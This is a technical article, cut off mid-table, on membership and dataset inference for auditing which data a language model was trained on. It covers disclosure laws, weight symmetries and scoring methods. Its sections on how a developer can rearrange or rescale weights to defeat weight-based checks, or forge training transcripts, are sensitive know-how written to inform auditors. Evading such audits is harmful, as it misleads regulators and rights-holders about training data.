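# Membership and dataset inference as evidence of training data when a model's weights have been disguised

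## Declared training data, finished models and the terms an auditor needs

Membership inference and dataset inference are statistical methods for working out which data a finished machine-learning model was trained on. Membership inference tests for a single text, while dataset inference tests for a whole collection. Both rely on the fact that a language model generally gives a text from its training data a higher probability than it otherwise would have. An auditor can measure this difference without the developer's help.

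The auditor starts with a finished model and a declared corpus, the data the developer says it used for training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a contest between a Prover, who trained a model on some dataset, and a Verifier, who wants to know which dataset it was. If the real dataset breaks a rule, the Prover has a reason to report a different one. They assume that the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will lie only when it expects not to be caught. This makes the auditor's job much easier, because a test can be far from infallible and still deter lying.

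Inspecting the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, may not help an auditor. A developer can alter them using a weight symmetry, a change that leaves the model's output on every input the same, until the file looks nothing like the one training produced. Because the outputs stay the same, they still reflect what the model learned from its data.

### Where developers declare their data

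The largest body of such declarations comes from the European Union. Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required the provider of any new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what goes into the summary. It covers every stage from pretraining, the initial training on a huge mass of text, to fine-tuning and alignment, but in much less detail than an auditor would like:

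- For the amount of text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. The middle box spans a factor of ten thousand.
- The provider names a public dataset only if it is "large", which means more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium. Smaller ones need just a general description.
- For pages that the provider's own crawlers collected, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. Smaller companies may list fewer.
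- For commercially licensed data it need only confirm that licences exist and state whether they cover text, images or something else.
- It reports whether it trained on user data or on the outputs of other AI models, and names those models if they are on the market.

The provider does not have to list individual works. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the same notice, the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content, so a novelist who suspects that a summary is false will have to find evidence elsewhere.

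The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The online tracker that grew out of their work, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It gives its top grades to small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

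California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" across twelve categories, and early filings have been vague. OpenAI's, as Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes it, names public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which would fit almost any large model. Orr also points to a motive for vagueness that has nothing to do with trade secrets: copyright suits have made it risky to be precise. The AI company xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case runs. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that refusal on 18 November 2026, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can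 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

More demanding declarations appear in proposals for treaties between states, none of which has been put into practice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors check both that each declared use of large-scale computing was what the state said it was and that no undeclared use existed. Their six layers of checking rely on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services, security features in chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors for things like power use. They expect the layers that depend on hardware to be open to circumvention until much more research is done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest re-running parts of a declared workload, but concede that a data centre both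 sides trust enough to do this in is "a tall order". A statistical test on the finished model is appealing largely because it needs no special chips or shared data centre, but it is far from a settled technique. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list the verification of training data among the field's unsolved problems.

### What training does to a text's probability

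A language model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. In pretraining, the developer's software shows the model real text, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the log-likelihood per token is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

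The score is in nats with natural logarithms. It is zero if the model assigned every token in the text a probability of 1, and it falls as those probabilities fall. Training minimizes the loss, $-L(x)$.

One small training step on $x$ moves the weights along the gradient $\nabla L(x)$, the direction that raises the score $L(x)$ fastest. If the step size is $\eta$, the score rises by about $\eta\,\lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. The same step changes the score of any other text $y$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(y)$. This change is also positive when $y$ resembles $x$, which is how a model gets better at text it has never seen. So an auditor looks for how much more the score of $x$ rose than the scores of similar texts that stayed out of the training data.

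An invented example shows the size of the problem. A village newsletter contains the sentence "The bakery on Marrow Street closes at noon." Two models are alike except that Model B's training data included the newsletter. Treating each word as one token and scoring the last five gives:

| Word | Probability from Model A (newsletter absent) | Probability from Model B (newsletter present) |
|---|---|---|
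| Marrow | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Street | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| closes | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| at | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| noon | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| **Log-likelihood per token** | **−3.19 nats** | **−2.41 nats** |

The gap of 0.78 nats is deliberately large. About four fifths of it comes from "Marrow" and "noon", the two words nobody could guess from general knowledge of English. "Street" and "at" contribute almost nothing, because Model A already gave them high probabilities.

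In a real audit there is no Model A. The auditor sees only the −2.41, and a bland sentence such as "We are closed on Sundays and public holidays" could easily score −1.5 on a model that was never trained on it. Auditors have two main ways to allow for this. One is a reference model, whose training data did not include the text and whose score indicates roughly how predictable the text is anyway. The other is a matched pair, in which the auditor compares the suspected text with one known to be outside the training data and of the same source, length and difficulty.

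Researchers call the extra gain memorization, but they use the word in two senses. Choi and colleagues use the milder one, defining memorization as the model's average loss on a set of held-out texts minus its loss on the text in question. They measured this in GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models, two families of small language models, at checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved throughout training. On average, memorization of each segment of the data peaked at the checkpoint saved right after the model had trained on that segment. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, and it disappeared when they scored GPT-2 against a shuffled data order instead of the true one. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the training data itself. But the peak faded gradually as training continued, and an auditor who has only the final weights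 can measure only what remains. The stronger sense of memorization is verbatim extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a training passage word for word from its opening. A model can memorize a text in the milder sense even if none of the text can be extracted this way.

### The tests and their error rates

A text that was in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. The simplest membership inference test computes a score for a text, such as its log-likelihood under the audited model minus its log-likelihood under a reference model, and classifies the text as a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

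Suppose an auditor tries this test on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, and it flags 300 of the members and 10 of the non-members. The true-positive rate, the share of members that the test correctly flags, is 30%. The false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, is 1%. If the auditor then runs the same test on 10,000 documents of which only 100 are members, it will flag about 30 members and about 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so more than three quarters of the flagged documents will be non-members.

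Lowering the threshold correctly flags more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC is useful for ranking methods but rather poor for judging evidence, because it averages over thresholds that no auditor would use. A test can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still detect almost no members at a false-positive rate low enough to support an accusation.

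A single score is weak evidence, so dataset inference pools many of them. The auditor pairs each text in a suspect collection with a comparable non-member and averages the differences in score. Dividing that average by the standard deviation of the differences gives the standardized effect. An effect of 0.1, for example, is far too small to show whether any one document was in the training data. The test statistic is the standardized effect times the square root of the number of pairs, so the same effect gives 1.0 with 100 pairs and about 3.2 with 1,000.

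The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developer had not used the collection at all. In the example it falls from about 0.16 with 100 pairs to about 0.0008 with 1,000. The probability that the developer is innocent also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with, though people often misread the second figure as a 0.08% chance of innocence. The p-value is reliable only if the paired texts are well matched. If the suspect texts are inherently easier to predict than their partners, enough pairs will produce a tiny p-value even for a model that never saw any of them.

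### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can do depends on which of three levels of access they have. With text-only access, they can send prompts and read the replies, as any chatbot user can. They can try to extract training text verbatim. They can also roughly estimate the probability of a short continuation by repeating the prompt many times, although a continuation with a probability of one in a million would take millions of tries. The developer can also add a filter that blocks recited passages before they reach the user, in which case a failed extraction proves very little.

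With token probabilities, the auditor can compute log-likelihoods directly if the interface returns a probability for every token of a text that the auditor supplies. Some interfaces might return them only for the model's own output or for the few most likely tokens, which is much less useful. With either sort of remote access, someone also has to make sure that the model under test is the right one, a concern Scher and Thiergart raise about evaluations between states.

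An auditor with the full weights can run the model on a private machine and compute an exact score for every text. No filter intervenes, and the developer doesn't learn which texts the auditor is checking. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train the model further to see how it responds.

A developer might also hand over a training transcript, a record of the training run that includes the data in the order it was used, the settings and the saved checkpoints. A dishonest developer can forge this evidence of the model's history.

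### Four claims about a corpus

A declaration of training data can contain four different claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The plainest declaration is "We used these data." A developer makes it when its EU summary names a public dataset. Usually an accuser wants to prove use and the developer does not, but the roles can reverse. Choi and colleagues mention that a regulator might want training to include data that make a model safer, and a developer could falsely claim to have used such data.

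A developer may deny training on specific data, such as the books of an author who opted out, or texts on writing cyber-exploits, which Choi and colleagues give as an example of harmful data. In these cases the auditor at least knows which texts to test.

The claim "We used nothing else" gives the auditor no list of data to test for. The undeclared material could be anything, including a pirated library, users' private messages or the outputs of a rival's model. Baker and colleagues face the same difficulty with computing power when they ask inspectors to rule out hidden data centres. Choi and colleagues think that even if the auditor has a full training transcript, any practical check is nearly certain to miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points, so they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

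The claim that a model came from a particular training run covers more than the contents of the corpus, since two runs on identical data with different random starting points end in different weights. Choi and colleagues require that a transcript's checkpoints be ones the declared training could have produced, and that the developer be unable to find a second, false dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training. Without limits on what counts as a valid run, a developer could trivially fake one by declaring that the weights started out at their final values.

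The most direct check is to retrain one segment. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and measures how far the result lies from the next checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. Hardware noise means the distance is never exactly zero, so the auditor has to set a tolerance. Retraining takes so much compute that the auditor can check only a small sample of segments this way. For the rest, Choi and colleagues add memorization tests that take less compute. The retraining check also compares weights position by position, so if someone has rearranged the final weights since the run ended, the last segment will fail even when the transcript is entirely true.

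## Which signals survive when the weights change but the outputs do not

Unlike the retraining check, a log-likelihood depends on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on every input therefore give every text the same log-likelihood.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the strictest kind of weight symmetry as a transformation $g$ for which

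$$f(g\cdot\theta,\, x) = f(\theta,\, x)$$

for every setting $\theta$ of the weights and every input $x$, where $f$ is the model's output. Now take any statistic $S$ that an auditor calculates from outputs alone, by some procedure $s$. Then

$$S(g\cdot\theta) = s\big(f(g\cdot\theta,\,\cdot)\big) = s\big(f(\theta,\,\cdot)\big) = S(\theta)$$

Rearranging a model's weights without changing its outputs doesn't affect signals computed from those outputs, such as the loss on one sentence or the p-value from a thousand matched pairs. The auditor can therefore use these signals without knowing whether anyone has rearranged the weights. If the auditor samples replies, the original and disguised models give each possible reply the same probability, though individual samples will differ by chance.

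A test that uses only a model's outputs performs the same after the weights are rearranged without changing those outputs, so a weak test with an AUC of 0.55 on the original model still has an AUC of 0.55. Outputs also can't show which of two equivalent sets of weights a training run produced, so they can't prove that a model came from a particular run.

Membership signals computed from a model's outputs are guaranteed to survive only if the disguised model gives the same outputs on every input. Zhao and colleagues also describe looser symmetries that preserve only the average loss over some distribution of data. Two models related in this way could have identical benchmark scores while one gives members of the training set higher probabilities than the other does. Further training, quantization and distillation change the outputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover them either.

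### The main symmetries of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read the residual stream and add their results to it.

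The neurons in a feed-forward block can be reordered without changing the block's output. A simple block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$ gives exactly the same output, because the second reordering undoes the first. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block, so each block has 3,072! equivalent orderings. Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, can be reordered in the same way. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) shows that the coordinates of the residual stream can be too, provided that every matrix connected to the stream uses the new order.

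**Paired rescaling.** Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its output weights by $\alpha$ is exact if $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$. The ReLU function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, has this property. The smoother functions GELU and SiLU do not, as Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, point out. But many newer models, including the LLaMA family, use a gated block:

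$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. No activation function acts on $W_{\text{up}}x$, so multiplying a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by the same constant leaves the output exactly unchanged, even when $\sigma$ is SiLU.

An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Without position information, the result depends on the query and key weights only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Replacing $W_K$ with $GW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $G^{-\top}W_Q$ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$, so this change of basis has no effect on the result. A similar change works for the weights that carry information out of the head. But many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends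 on the token's position (RoPE). The query-key change is then exact only if $G$ commutes with all those rotations, which rules out most choices. *DartQuant* (2025), a method that rotates models to make them easier to quantize, applies its query-key rotation while the model runs, because RoPE makes that rotation hard to build into the weights.

**Rotating the residual stream.** An orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves lengths and angles, can also rotate the whole stream. Matrices that write to the stream absorb $Q$, and matrices that read from it absorb $Q^\top$. The obstacle is the normalization step before each block. The usual version, RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division, because it preserves the vector's length, but each gain belongs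 to a particular coordinate. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2 and the normalized vector is (1, 0). Applying the gains leaves it at (1, 0). If a quarter turn comes first, the vector becomes (0, 1), the gains make it (0, 2), and turning back gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, conclude from this that rotation changes the outputs of models such as LLaMA and Mistral, and say they know of no widely deployed model where it would be exact. This is true only while the gains stay where they are. Multiplying by fixed gains is a linear operation, so it can move into the next weight matrix, leaving every gain equal to 1. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating models for 4-bit quantization, and the rotation is then exact. An older normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction of the stream. *Generalized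 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives an identity that, for a single vector with $D$ coordinates, amounts to

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{Mx}{\lVert Mx\rVert}\odot\alpha + \beta, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

In LayerNorm, $\alpha$ denotes the learned gains, $\beta$ the learned offsets, and $M$ the mean subtraction. The subtraction is also linear, and *SliceGPT* (2024) folds the linear parts of LayerNorm into neighbouring matrices before applying any rotation.

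This list is not complete, and Kozyra and Bronstein do not claim that their longer one is. Zhao and colleagues report proofs of completeness for some simple networks, but ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries. For example, if a neuron never becomes active, its output weights can take any value. Anyone who compares weights has to allow for each symmetry separately. Thakur and Khoury's score for whether two models share an ancestor survives reordering and rescaling but not rotation. The argument from outputs covers every symmetry, including any not yet discovered.

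Experiments agree with the algebra. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with rescaled and reordered copies. A similarity score based on outputs stayed at 1.0000 for both copies, while one based on raw weights fell to 0.597 for the rescaled copy and 0.386 for the reordered one. Thakur and Khoury shuffled feed-forward neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models, and a standard measure of weight similarity lost more than 93% of its signal every time.

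### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows why some internal measurements don't survive. It has one input $x$, two ReLU neurons with input weights 2 and −1, and output weights 3 and 4:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

At $x = 1$ the second neuron is inactive and the output is $3 \times 2 = 6$. Now multiply the first neuron's input weight by 10, divide its output weight by 10, and swap the two neurons. The input weights are now −1 and 20, the output weights are 4 and 0.3, and the output is still $0.3 \times 20 = 6$. Both versions give 4 at $x = -1$, and they agree at every other input too.

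The two networks have different gradients. For the active neuron at $x = 1$, the derivative of the output with respect to the input weight equals the output weight, and the derivative with respect to the output weight equals the neuron's activation. In the original network these are 3 and 2, so the gradient over the two weights has size $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$. In the rescaled network they are 0.3 and 20, so the size is about 20. The swap does not affect the size, which does not depend on the order of the gradient's entries.

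A small training step also makes the two networks behave differently. With a step size of 0.01 along the gradient, the original weights become 2.03 and 3.02, and the output rises from 6 to 6.13. The rescaled weights become 20.003 and 0.5, and the output rises from 6 to 10.00. An auditor who trains a model further to see how it responds is therefore partly measuring how someone scaled its neurons.

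### Sorting the membership statistics

The table sorts common membership statistics by whether the main symmetries change them, ignoring rounding error. Min-K% averages the log-likelihoods of only a text's least probable tokens.

| Statistic | Reordering neurons | Paired rescaling | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, difference from a reference model, Min-K%, verbatim extraction | Same | Same | Same |
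| Attention maps | Same | Same | Same |
| Activations of feed-forward neurons | Same values, new order | Change | Same |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | Same | Same | Change |
| Size of the weight gradient, or effect of one gradient step | Same | Changes | Same, unless gains moved into the weights |
| Effect of adding equal random noise to all weights | Same on average | Changes | Same on average, unless gains moved into the weights |

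The signals in the top row require only the model's replies or token probabilities. The statistics that disguising the weights could alter all require access to the model's internals, so an auditor with more access has more statistics to check.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that combines measurements that survive disguised weights with others that may not. The test takes one gradient step that makes the model worse at the tested text, then feeds seven numbers into a classifier. Three are measured before the step: the loss, the raw score of the correct token, and the position of the final internal vector along a fixed random direction. The other four are the same three measured after the step and the distance the internal vector moved. Reordering feed-forward neurons changes none of the seven. Rescaling does not change the first three but can change the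 other four. Rotation changes both positions along the random direction, unless the auditor rotates that direction too. It is also unclear whether members should drift less or more, because the paper's abstract describes smaller drift for members and its introduction describes stronger drift.

Attention maps record how much each token attends to each of the others. They survive better than most other internal measurements because a change of basis cancels before the model computes them. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) builds a membership test from these maps. One of its measures averages over all the heads in a layer, so reordering the heads does not affect it. Others compare each head with the same-numbered head in the next layer, so reordering changes which heads are compared. But the original numbering was arbitrary, so a new classifier fitted to the reordered model might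 do about as well.

Activations vary more than outputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that different sets of weights can compute the same function with different hidden activations. A classifier that looks for a pattern in neuron 512 stops working if that neuron moves to another position. But some summaries of activations survive. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares models using a matrix $X$ with one row of activations per text. Its score depends only on the dot products between rows, $XX^\top$. Reordering or rotating the columns leaves these products unchanged, and a scaling factor common to all the columns cancels out of the score. Different factors for different neurons do not cancel. REEF tests whether one model derives from another, but a membership test could use the same products.

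An auditor can only partly fix a gradient test by recalibrating it on known members and non-members with the rearranged model. Rescaling gives some neurons more influence than others, so it changes some texts' gradients by a larger factor than others and can alter their ranking. It would be better to put the weights into a standard form first, for example by rescaling each ReLU neuron until its input and output weights are equally large. Both versions of the two-neuron network then have an active neuron whose input and output weights are both $\sqrt{6}$, with a gradient of about 3.5. Zhao and colleagues describe researchers using standard forms like this to compare trained networks. A standard form removes only the symmetries that the auditor knows about.

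### Rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even a weight change that mathematically preserves the outputs can alter them slightly. Reordering neurons keeps every weight the same but changes the order in which the computer adds terms, which can alter the last digits of a sum. Rotation replaces nearly every weight with a new number. If the developer saves the result in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change each weight by up to about 0.4%.

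Thakur and Khoury accept a rearranged model only if its outputs move by at most 0.0001. They don't give a unit for this limit, so comparing it with a membership effect in nats can't show that rounding is negligible. Most of their rearranged models were also small networks trained on made-up regression problems, whose outputs are not probabilities.

For a language model the unit makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the limit applies to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The log-probability of a token is

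$$\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_y$ is that token's logit. If no logit moves by more than 0.0001, neither term can move by more than 0.0001, so the log-probability moves by at most 0.0002 nats. The same bound holds for the average over a text. Now suppose instead that the limit applies to probabilities. Model A gave "Marrow" a probability of 0.0002 in the bakery sentence. A fall to 0.0001 would pass the check and cost that word 0.69 nats, or 0.14 nats per token over the five scored words. An error of that size could swamp a real membership effect.

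With the limit on logits, rounding errors are probably too small to matter. If the differences within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a standardized effect of 0.1 is 0.03 nats, while rounding can change the difference in a pair by at most 0.0004 nats. There is also no obvious reason for rounding to favour members over non-members.

Verbatim extraction is a little more fragile. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch which one the model outputs, and the rest of the passage may then differ. This should be rare in passages the model has memorized well, because the correct next token is usually clearly more probable than the others.

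### What the tokenizer can show

These symmetries also leave unchanged the tokenizer, the separate component that splits text into tokens, which carries some evidence of its own. Developers usually build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols. A string that is common on one website and rare elsewhere can therefore become a single token. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

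Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokenizer's vocabulary shows which websites it was trained on. They took about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. To test a site, they trained 96 more tokenizers, some with that site's pages and some without, and looked for tokens that tended to appear only when the site was included. They then counted how many of those tokens were in the tokenizer under test. The AUC rose from 0.69 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.77 for one of 200,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 27% to 35% of the sites used in training. A classifier that saw only the words on each site, and no tokenizer, scored 0.513, so differences in wording between the two halves do not explain the result. Comparing the order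 of all the merges, or how well the tokenizer compressed a site, did no better than guessing.

This is useful because the researchers trained realistic tokenizers from scratch and knew which sites were in the training data. For a commercial tokenizer, they could show that distinctive tokens exist but had no list of training sites to check against. The test misses at least about two thirds of member sites at that error rate, so finding no distinctive tokens is only weak evidence that a site wasn't used.

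Even a correct result applies only to the tokenizer's training data. Tong and colleagues assume that this data represents the model's training data, but it may not. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, whose training text was only one of GPT-3's sources. A tokenizer borrowed from another company carries traces of that company's data. A tokenizer fixed before pretraining contains no trace of texts the developer collected later, including those used in post-training. If the developer used a site's text to build the tokenizer but excluded it from the model's training data, the tokenizer cannot reveal the exclusion.

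## Scoring a single document

To test whether a document was in a model's training data, auditors usually start from the probabilities that the model gives the document's tokens. Several scores combine these probabilities into a single number, and they differ mainly in how they allow for text that is easy to predict even without training on it. Below, $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the token at position $t$ given the tokens before it, and a higher score always means stronger evidence of membership.

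### The main scores

The simplest score, known as the loss attack, is the log-likelihood per token, $L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t$. It makes no allowance for predictable text.

The zlib ratio tries to correct for this with an ordinary compression program:

$$\text{Zlib}(x) = \frac{\sum_t \ell_t}{\text{size of } x \text{ in bytes after compression}}$$

Zlib shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier ones, so boilerplate shrinks a lot. Suppose two texts both have a total log-probability of −300 nats, but one compresses to 200 bytes and the other to 400. Dividing log-probability by compressed size gives scores of −1.5 and −0.75. The second text is more suspicious because the model predicted it equally well even though it has more content. Zlib can only find repeated strings, though, so it can't shorten a sentence just because its meaning makes it predictable.

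Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens. If $m$ is the set of the $K$% of positions with the lowest log-probabilities, then

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{t \in m} \ell_t$$

The reasoning is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. In the bakery example, the two least probable of the five scored words average −5.87 nats under Model A and −4.37 under Model B. This gap of 1.5 nats is nearly twice the gap in the plain average, but an average over fewer tokens is noisier.

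Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for how uncertain the model was at that position. It averages the lowest $K$% of the values

$$\frac{\ell_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $p_t(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the log-probability under the same distribution. A probability of 0.05 can mean very different things. If the model gave 20 words 0.05 each, then $\ell_t - \mu_t$ is zero and the actual word was no surprise. If it gave another word 0.95, the difference is −2.8.

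Averaging $\ell_t - \mu_t$ over all tokens, without dividing by $\sigma_t$ or selecting the lowest values, gives a related score called surprise. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract $\lambda$ times the model's entropy, $-\mu_t$, from its loss. With $\lambda = 1$, this is surprise with the sign reversed, except that they count only the first occurrence of each token. They prove that subtracting the entropy reduces noise when loss and entropy vary together, as long as $\lambda$ is not too large.

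All of these scores need only the audited model. The reference ratio also needs a reference model $R$:

$$L_M(x) - L_R(x) = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

The catch is that the ratio picks up every difference between the two models, and membership is only one of them.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) uses many reference models to find out how much a text's score varies by chance. The auditor trains some models with the text in their data and others without it, fits a bell curve to each group's scores, and computes

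$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\big(L_M(x)\big)}{p_{\text{out}}\big(L_M(x)\big)}$$

Suppose models trained with the text score −2.95 nats on average, models trained without it score −3.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the audited model scores −2.93, that score is about 2.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. An offline version needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the text and measures how unusual the audited score is compared with theirs. With a single reference model and the same variance assumed for every text, it ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does.

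### Old text against new text

Early studies of membership inference on large language models reported AUCs of around 0.8 on data split by date. Benchmarks such as WikiMIA took members from before 2017 and non-members from after 2023, so the two sets mention different people and events. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recounts that Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed a classifier with no access to the model could do well on several of these benchmarks, including WikiMIA. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues used a cleaner split, comparing the training and test portions of the Pile, a public text collection, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The attacks did barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the huge corpus, which the model sees about once, and to near-duplicates that blur the line between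 member and non-member.

A poorly matched split between members and non-members can lower a test's score as well as raise it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the same sources and have similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and dates. A classifier given only the words scored 0.50. Replacing the matched members with random ones raised the AUC on a collection of mathematical web pages by 0.29 for perplexity (which ranks texts exactly as loss does) and lowered it by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. On the matched version, the zlib ratio, one of the oldest scores, had the highest AUC of the 15 that need no labelled examples, at 0.68.

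### A randomized experiment on OLMo 2

The AUC on a clean split may be poor either because training leaves hardly any trace of a document or because the scores are bad at finding that trace. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can distinguish these explanations.

Banaei and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes its data, code and checkpoints. AI2 pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then ran a 50-billion-token stage called mid-training, in which the learning rate (which scales the size of each training step) fell steadily to zero. Banaei and colleagues reran mid-training from its starting checkpoint. Because a random seed fixes the order of the data, they could feed in the same chunks of text in the same order as AI2, except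 where they substituted their own documents. AI2's original run therefore gave them a model for comparison, trained on the same data without the added documents.

The researchers used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. They grouped documents of the same kind and similar length, sorted each group by how well the starting checkpoint predicted its documents, and paired neighbours. They then added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. Some went in more than once, for a total of 12,414 copies, which took up 0.197% of the positions in the stage.

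The non-members also had to be absent from the model's training data. The researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates before training began. Their main results use the 4,832 screened pairs whose member was added exactly once. These documents were new to the model, but each member's single copy was added in mid-training, and the results might differ for a document seen early in pretraining.

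The gain of a document $d$ is the difference between its scores under the treated model and the twin, and the effect of training is the average difference in gain within pairs:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d), \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}}) - \tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big]$$

Subtracting the partner's gain is essential because most of an included paper's gain does not come from its own inclusion. The arXiv papers left out of training still gained 0.0421 nats per token, probably because the treated model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. A paper's own inclusion added only 0.0232 nats on top of that.

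### What one exposure leaves behind

One exposure raised a document's score by 0.0221 nats per token on average, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.022. The effect is tiny but certainly real, because the member gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs and the average lies 40 standard deviations from what coin flips alone would produce. The table shows how well different scores detect this effect.

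| Reference model | Score | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
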